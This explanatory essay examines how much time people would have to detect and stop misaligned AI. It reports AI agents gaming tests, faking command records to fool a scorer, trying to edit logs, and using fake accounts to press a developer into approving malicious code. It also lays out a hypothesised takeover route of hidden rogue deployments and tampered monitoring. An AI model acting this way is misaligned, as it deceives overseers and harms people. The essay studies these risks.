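Developers may also learn about an ability long after it appears. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model as of October 2026. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet.

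METR concluded in May 2026 that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small, concealed rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust over the following months.

### When a model recognizes the test

To conceal that it is dangerous, an AI also has to know when people are watching. Researchers call one form of this evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. This makes good test results hard to interpret, even without a treacherous turn.

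A dispute over tests of Mythos 5 and newer models shows how hard it is to interpret a model's good behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise set by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. But they disagreed about whether training had improved the newer models or those models were better at realizing that they were in a test.

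If training is the explanation, the fault is shrinking, but if test awareness is, the fault may be just as large and harder to see. The improvement that Anthropic measured in its own simulated exercise could have either explanation. Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 did some of its worst damage because it believed that a real environment was a test, whereas a scheming model with the same belief would have behaved well.

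METR had raised the issue a year earlier, in October 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on an older model, Opus 4. METR warned that the report's conclusions about the model's behavior and the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident, partly because of how the report handled evaluation awareness. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely because the model's abilities were limited.

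Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also judged it very unlikely that they had a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. Anthropic based this second claim on four weaker arguments, each concluding that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining moderate arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they can't all fail together. But two of the four relied on experience with earlier models and on the company's alignment assessment, and a model that was good at hiding could undermine both. Anthropic acknowledged much of this, listing among the limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

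In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Limited capabilities will no longer be a reason to think the risk is low once models get stronger, and people would then depend on the detection methods that METR doubts.

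### Would an imperfect concealer slip?

Optimists have a good reply, which is that a model has to conceal its misalignment every time to avoid detection. Suppose a model faces 10,000 occasions on which a slip would expose it. If it slips once in 10,000 occasions on average, it has only a 37 percent chance of staying hidden. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to slip less than once in about 95,000. These figures assume that slips are independent, which somewhat favors the optimists' argument, but models are still unlikely to go from never hiding anything to concealing this reliably in one generation.

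One caught case can also inform everyone, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to go back through its own records. If a company caught a model deliberately hiding its aims, others would know to look for the same thing in their own models.

Whether this works depends on what developers do after they catch something. If they only penalize the behavior that gave the model away, they may get what Google got by accident, a model that shows less while doing more. It helps to keep some detection methods out of training, so that the model never gets practice at defeating them. People also have to recognize a slip as a sign of a badly hidden aim, when it can look a lot like a bug.

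A dangerous AI therefore seems less likely to give no warning at all than to give a series of debatable warnings that later stop. Current models have already caused noticeable harm before becoming capable of reliable concealment, so some incidents have already occurred. It will be harder to know what it means if incidents become rarer. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute already disagree about how to interpret this in the newer Claude models.

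## How much time would capability growth leave?

People could still shut down the agents that caused the incidents of 2026. How long that stays true depends partly on how fast AI improves, because a misaligned AI would need certain abilities before it could resist a shutdown. A slow response can still come in time if those abilities are years away, but if they are weeks away, only arrangements already in place will help.

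### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they would last, because that determines how people could respond. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, so governments could set up commissions, negotiate treaties and start again if their first attempt failed. A moderate takeoff would take months or years. People could respond, but mostly with the institutions and security systems they already had, since new ones take too long to build. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, humanity could lose before anyone noticed anything unusual, and the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.

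In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff would require growth of about 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never come close to, and it might well fall into Bostrom's moderate category. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, with AI visibly transforming the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

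Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said AIs could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. World output is nowhere near completing a four-year doubling. If Christiano is right, the danger could arrive before economic statistics show anything unusual.

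### Counting the doublings

Suppose a single number could measure an AI's ability to resist shutdown, and that to resist successfully, an AI would need eight times the level at which the first serious failure happened. Reaching that level would take three doublings. If each doubling takes four months, people have 12 months between the failure and the point at which shutdown might no longer work, or three months if each doubling takes one month.

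Each doubling could also take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, the three doublings take 4 + 2.8 + 1.96 months, or about 8.8 months.

No one has measured the factor of 8. It could be 2, which would leave only one doubling time to act, or it could be 1,000. The table shows how the time left, in months, depends on the factor.

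| Gap between first failure and resisting shutdown | Doublings | Four months each | One month each | Four months, then 30% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 times | 3 | 12 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 64 times | 6 | 24 | 6 | 11.8 |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 40 | 10 | 13.0 |

A gap of 1,024 instead of 8 gives people more than two extra years if each doubling takes four months, but only about four extra months if doublings keep getting shorter. The last column can never exceed 13.3 months, however large the gap. No real technology improves without limit, so progress would have to slow down eventually, but perhaps only after AI had passed the dangerous level.

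The time left also depends on how defenses change. Suppose security improves enough each year to double the level an AI needs. An AI whose level doubles every four months gains a quarter of a doubling each month, while the defenders gain a twelfth. The gap then closes by only a sixth of a doubling per month, so the 12 months become 18. Against an AI that doubles every month, the same security improvements extend three months to less than three and a half. Defenses can also get worse. A company that gave its agents much wider access to its own systems might immediately halve the level they needed, which would cut the 12 months to eight.

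### When AI does AI research

The doublings might come faster because AI can help to build better AI. If AI does more of the work of writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results, research goes faster and produces better AI, which speeds up research again. This is called recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement equals the research effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. AI adds to the effort, but the difficulty may also rise.

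Limited computing power could slow the loop. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and if a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their experiments. The largest training runs also take months, however clever the researcher. And researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

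Forethought, a research organization, studied in 2025 whether the loop could sustain itself through better software alone, with no additional chips. Its researchers summarized diminishing returns in a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in quality when total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest version, AI does all the research, so doubling the quality of the software also doubles the effort going into the next round. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

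> 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, which is the 30 percent shortening in the table. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer than the last, and the three doublings would take 16.6 months instead of 8.8. Whether there is a software explosion depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and *r* is hard to estimate precisely enough to tell.

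Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of about 1.2, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling would take 11 percent less time than the one before. They estimated a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one. These estimates start from AI that can already do all AI research, so they leave out any warning time before then.

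### What forecasters expect

Davidson built an earlier model in 2023 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covered spending on chips as well as better software, and assumed that AI would automate more tasks as its effective computing power grew. Davidson's central estimate was that going from AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it would take about three years. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because researchers can measure some of the speed-up that Davidson had to guess.

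The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, expects a faster takeoff. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the 65 percent figure to about 75 percent.

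The group also has a mathematical model, which originally used METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete to estimate how much effective computing power full coding automation would need. But nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this a huge weakness. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, which assumes that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling. For an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast as before, that quantity is 0.5, so one doubling brings the speed-up to 2 times and the next to 3.

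Over the past year, forecasters have moved their dates much earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

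Other models give later dates. METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 forecast by the researcher Thomas Kwa. He simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters and got 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032. Kwa published this forecast before the measurements that changed the AI Futures Project's own forecast.

An early date for full automation of AI research doesn't by itself imply a short window to act. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson had become much more confident that full automation was near, but only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterward. Even without that acceleration, Davidson expected automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and thought people couldn't handle that. At that pace, a capability gap that would have taken 12 months to close would take four to six.

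### Has AI already sped up its own development?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast because of a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing data on the company's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half.

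The public evidence that capability growth is accelerating comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

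Outsiders can't fully check that last figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But the bottleneck analysis is among the parts Anthropic redacted, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The size of the speed-up surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

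To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on this assessment, estimated the required speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labor, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra put the required speed-up in labor at about 10 times. Anthropic employees had informally estimated 12 times.

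If Cotra is right, AI is already speeding up AI research considerably, but with sharply diminishing returns, since ten times the labor has produced only twice the progress. Whether the acceleration continues depends on whether AI can keep multiplying labor faster than the work gets harder. Cotra thinks that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

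Davidson concluded that a doubling of progress without faster growth in computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labor hardly helps unless computing power grows too. But Davidson thought a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and had always considered that version of the theory more plausible.

The doubling has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance with that jump, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic, which showed no such jump until late 2025, may have got the same benefit from reasoning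 training later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures, but it found no sign of acceleration on the fourth.

This is a good reason not to read too much into the public data. A one-time gain from a new training method shortens the window once, while a feedback loop could keep shortening it. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust its judgment.

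Google DeepMind seems to have had a different experience. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

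The two statements could both be true, even though they sound contradictory. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace. The loop would then be running but not yet shortening the window. The situation may also have changed between October and late November.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR has skilled professionals do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty,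 not how long an agent can work on its own.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and it has doubled faster since 2024. In April 2026, Kokotajlo put the recent doubling time at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also gives four months. If the ability to resist shutdown grew at the same rate, an eightfold gap, or three doublings, would take 21 months to close at the seven-month pace and 12 months at the four-month pace.

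The latest models have become too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the January 2026 revision of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks.

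In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra gave a reason to expect time horizons to grow even faster. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs. Once an agent can reliably do two weeks of work, a team of agents might be able to keep a project going almost indefinitely by planning it and dividing up the work. Cotra had predicted in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but a month later thought it would pass 100 hours.

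In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that time horizons estimated from benchmark scores greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compared these estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimate for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the benchmark-based estimate was still 33 times as high. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

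If Naam is right about the growth rate, people have longer than the benchmarks suggest. But the comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Real work at an AI company is also messier than some things a misaligned AI might try to do, such as breaking into a server. An agent can tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and AI is improving fastest at tasks where success is easy to check.

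### What does a fall in loss mean?

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. A lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a measure that companies could share when setting safety standards.

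*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports results for 13 models since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to falling about 14 percent.

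This does not mean that AI is now progressing seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar losses, even though AI improved enormously in between (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Most of OpenAI's gains in those years came from training after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

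The discrepancy has reversed, with loss now falling much faster than before while two capability indices have stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the loss curve may instead be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample was small.

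Even if the fall is real, AI may not have caused it. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it succeeded in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large amount of unused computing power all at once. Progress should slow once that backlog runs out. Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

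In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan added that recent growth in capabilities had come more from better algorithms than from more computing power. A government that tracked only how many chips each company used could therefore miss much of an acceleration.

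### Would the same measures show when AI can resist shutdown?

These measures are all proxies for how hard an AI would be to shut down, which nobody has measured directly. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the pace of AI research shows how quickly abilities are changing but not which abilities AI has. Time horizons are a closer proxy because they are based on carrying out tasks. But in METR's standard tests, nobody is trying to stop the agent. An AI resisting shutdown would face people searching for it, changing passwords and disconnecting machines.

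Even on ordinary work, models with similar scores can perform very differently. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on Epoch AI's own work. Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's study of whether AI agents inside four leading companies could start rogue deployments. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a large rogue deployment could not have stayed hidden from an active investigation or survived a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as success was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

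An AI would need all of these skills to survive a serious shutdown effort, so the length of the window depends on the skill it gains last. That skill may be improving more slowly than time horizons suggest. Newsroom America reports that AI was still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding in METR's November tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

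Stealth and strategy may not keep improving slowly, because AI that speeds up research could also speed up work on these skills. METR's assessment from early 2026 gives one data point on the trend that matters most. A second assessment using the same methods would give a first rough estimate of the doubling time, and METR's staff have said they could repeat this kind of assessment periodically.

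## Does slow progress guarantee time to act?

If AI takes ten years instead of one to become able to resist shutdown, people have longer to stop it. That helps only if they remain able and willing to stop it for most of those years. Several writers have described how slow progress could gradually weaken their ability or will to do so. The point of no return could then pass long before any AI was in charge.

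### Too late, years before a takeover

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples in *The date of AI Takeover*, a company has built a superhuman agent and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own agents, and there isn't time to persuade them of the danger. Once one of them deploys its agent, only another misaligned AI would be strong enough to oppose it. The agent might still take years to conquer the world. The company has a strong warning, because it knows it can't align its own agent, but switching off its own machines wouldn't stop anyone else's.

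In another example, fairly weak AIs spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve faster than anyone's ability to align them, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. Researchers might publish evidence that alignment is falling behind, but most people would focus on the rising profits.

Kokotajlo's remaining example requires AI to be good only at persuasion. In it, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. The factions with the most money and data have the best tools and hold everyone's attention, and they treat any warning sign as another issue to fight over.

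A slower pace would help most with the contained agent, because it would leave time to find a fix or to talk to rival developers. It would help less with economic dependence or broken public debate, both of which could worsen the longer AI is in use.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano told two longer stories of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the one he called a "whimper", trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is much easier to test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice than whether you have helped him work out if he should. As AI improves, institutions get far better at hitting their measurable targets, and the targets drift away from what people wanted. A police force trying to cut crime might end up with AI that suppresses complaints and hides the force's failures.

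People would notice some of this, and for a while they would fix it by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system would become too complicated to repair without AI, and the AI doing the repairs would also be optimizing for something measurable. Christiano thought people might never reach a consensus that things had gone wrong. There would be populist anger and real disagreement among experts, while people kept getting richer. No one could tell from this which machine to switch off, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

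The "bang" resembles a treacherous turn by many AI systems at once. Systems that seek influence would do well in training and make themselves useful at first. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money. People would understand the danger in general terms but not know how widespread it was. A remedy would also be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning shot before acting.

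Christiano saw a problem with waiting for a medium-sized failure, which may never happen if developers are good at stopping small ones early. This complicates the optimists' argument that companies fix what they can see. Fixing each small failure is right, but it also removes evidence that might have justified a more expensive remedy.

In this story the end comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people depend on them too heavily to recover. It could also come without violence, for example if military leaders give an order, find that nothing happens, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

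On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people couldn't simply undo such a handover. Once they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from trying.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI has to seek power or deceive anyone. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labor. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every government could end up in that position.

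A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would tend to lose to competitors that didn't. Fixing a problem in one area could also cause one in another. For example, if a state taxed AI profits to support people without jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

There would be plenty of signals. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. But nobody knows what level of any of these would be dangerous, and more familiar statistics could be misleading. GDP might boom, and in a simplified, illustrative model from the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A shutdown would seem a strange response, since each AI might be doing exactly what its owner had asked.

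Gradual disempowerment need not involve misaligned AI, but it could take away people's means of dealing with a misaligned AI. A government that had automated its army, tax office and courts would have fewer ways to act against one that appeared later.

### From a hidden deployment to loss of control

Christiano expected that if AI progressed faster, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra described a roughly similar scenario. Cotra had just helped METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Platformer quotes Cotra as concluding that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was judging how far the agents' behavior had moved since the reward hacks of six months earlier, not estimating the probability of a takeover.

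Cotra also wrote that within six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. Some readers took this as a forecast of takeover by early 2027, but Cotra clarified that the six months applied only to agents being able to take this first step.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the incident, describes the rest of the route. Agents are given a task they can't complete honestly. They gain enough access to launch new agents, as an employee could, and set them to work on better ways to cheat. No person knows the new agents exist, so nobody limits their budget or checks what they do. To stay hidden, the group tampers with the logs and monitoring tools that could expose it.

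Meanwhile the company keeps training new models, every few weeks at the current pace. The rogue agents send each one instructions for joining them, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal from the start. The company's own research can therefore make the group more capable. The company is also handing more of that research to AI, and in time the group controls how the company runs and what it builds. By then governments and armies may depend on the company's models, which would let the group seize power by force.

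| Step | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work together against the rules | About 1,200 agents shared ways to cheat in July 2026 | Whether agents with other kinds of tasks would do the same |
| They start a rogue deployment | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster on July 19 | That agents would use such access to launch others in secret |
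| They hide it | Agents faked records of their own commands to fool an automated scorer | That they would do this to fool people, and keep it up for months |
| They bring in newer models | Agents based on a different model found the earlier agents' messages and built on their work | Deliberate recruitment, or tampering with training data |
| They take over the company | AI companies are handing research to AI | That a rogue group would control the AI doing it |
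| They seize power outside it | Governments and armies are using more AI | Everything else |

The observed steps were also cruder than the route requires. The administrator access on July 19 finally triggered OpenAI's alarm, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The agents had been very conspicuous, and OpenAI shut them down quickly. In the week the investigators studied, agents tried to edit their past logs but never succeeded. METR had earlier found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones, which also suggests that the main uncertainty is whether a deployment could last.

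Cotra replies that the agents weren't trying to hide from people but easily might have been. They had read a paper describing how their test was scored, believed that an AI would check their records, and began large projects to fool it. Cotra thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, the agents would probably have worked just as hard to fool them. Reading the staff's Slack messages and agreeing to keep quiet isn't obviously harder than what they did. Nobody has tested this on the main model involved, because OpenAI cut off access to it.

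### Why the next warning might be less clear

In the same interview, Cotra said that the July incident might be the clearest warning of loss of control that people ever get. The agents were skilled enough to do something dramatic, but they barely thought about people and so left a lot of evidence. Later agents will probably pay more attention to people. For instance, companies might start using human judgments in training, which would teach agents to consider what people notice.

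A worse incident could also attract less attention. A rogue deployment that stole computing power and tampered with future models might never leave the company, leaving no outside victim to raise the alarm. Even in July, the agents didn't really need to attack Hugging Face. Anyone who investigated might find doctored logs, or agents that no longer reasoned in English, and would have to ask another AI what had happened.

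The July investigators already depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the agents' records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but admitted they might have missed some, Platformer reports. AI models make so many ordinary mistakes that a deliberate one wouldn't stand out.

Even so, clumsy incidents may continue, because many companies run agents and the less careful agents will probably keep getting caught. But a company with a more advanced model could dismiss those agents' failures as a fault it had already fixed.

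### Can people correct course as they go?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argued that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it has begun, and can then respond more effectively than they could today, with powerful AI to help them. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own capital, and governments could tax AI's income at more than 50 percent. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so few leaders would have to agree, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where things were heading.

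Davidson therefore thought it more likely that a small group would end up with most of the power than that everyone would lose it. It seemed to him about ten times less likely that everyone would lose power even with the technical alignment problem solved than that there would be extreme concentration of power, or than that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe.

This is a strong reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but it is much weaker against Cotra's route because it needs AI advisers that people can trust. Davidson also said that once the risk of an AI takeover is apparent, it may be too late to respond. He tried to build the best case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, so most never hear the truthful advice.

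Repeated correction can also fail inside the company. Cotra pointed out that a developer that replaces a misbehaving model may end up with one that still has the problem but doesn't show it.

A more basic reply is that people can reverse their dependence on AI if they are willing to accept the hardship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so heavy reliance on AI isn't enough. The time left to act depends on how fast going back becomes harder.

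Suppose AI takes over another 8 percent of all the work in a country each year, people could quickly take back half of AI's work, and voters would accept losing up to 20 percent of output. Switching the AI off would cut output by 4 percent after one year and by 20 percent, the voters' limit, after five. If AI spread half as fast, the loss would take ten years to reach that limit. But if people's skills had faded so that they could take back only a quarter of the work, it would take three years and four months at the original pace.

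These numbers are invented, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the skills could fade. Institutions delegate to AI because human judgment seems slow and expensive, so people get less practice and become less able to challenge the AI's decisions. A gradual retreat would be less disruptive than a sudden one, so a country might still manage it after the limit had passed. But it would be competing with countries that hadn't retreated, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They still think people can intervene successfully now.

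Finally, a drift that lasts for years should be visible to voters, courts and investors. A twelve-year drift would span three elections in a country that votes every four years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. Workers have resisted before, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and screenwriters demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so they are unlikely to drift at the same speed.

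Jedlička is right that people will fight back, but they may not win. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc in its defense. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so protest should be most effective before AI can replace them. Public pressure also works only on problems the public can see, such as job losses, and voters can't see unauthorized agents inside an AI company.

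### How much is the extra time worth?

Cotra agreed that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but didn't think it obvious that they would catch one just because they had twice as long. How much the extra time helps depends on whether the deployment gets harder to find. If a company has a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, it has a 47 percent chance of finding it within six months and 72 percent within a year. If the monthly chance starts at 10 percent but halves every month as the agents learn to hide, the company has an 18 percent chance within six months and only 19 percent within a year.

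The same reasoning applies to slow economic or political drift. Slowness gives people more chances to correct the drift, which helps while they still have the skills, bargaining power and reliable information to succeed. If they are losing these as the drift continues, most of the benefit comes from the early attempts, when the signals are weakest and action is hardest to justify.

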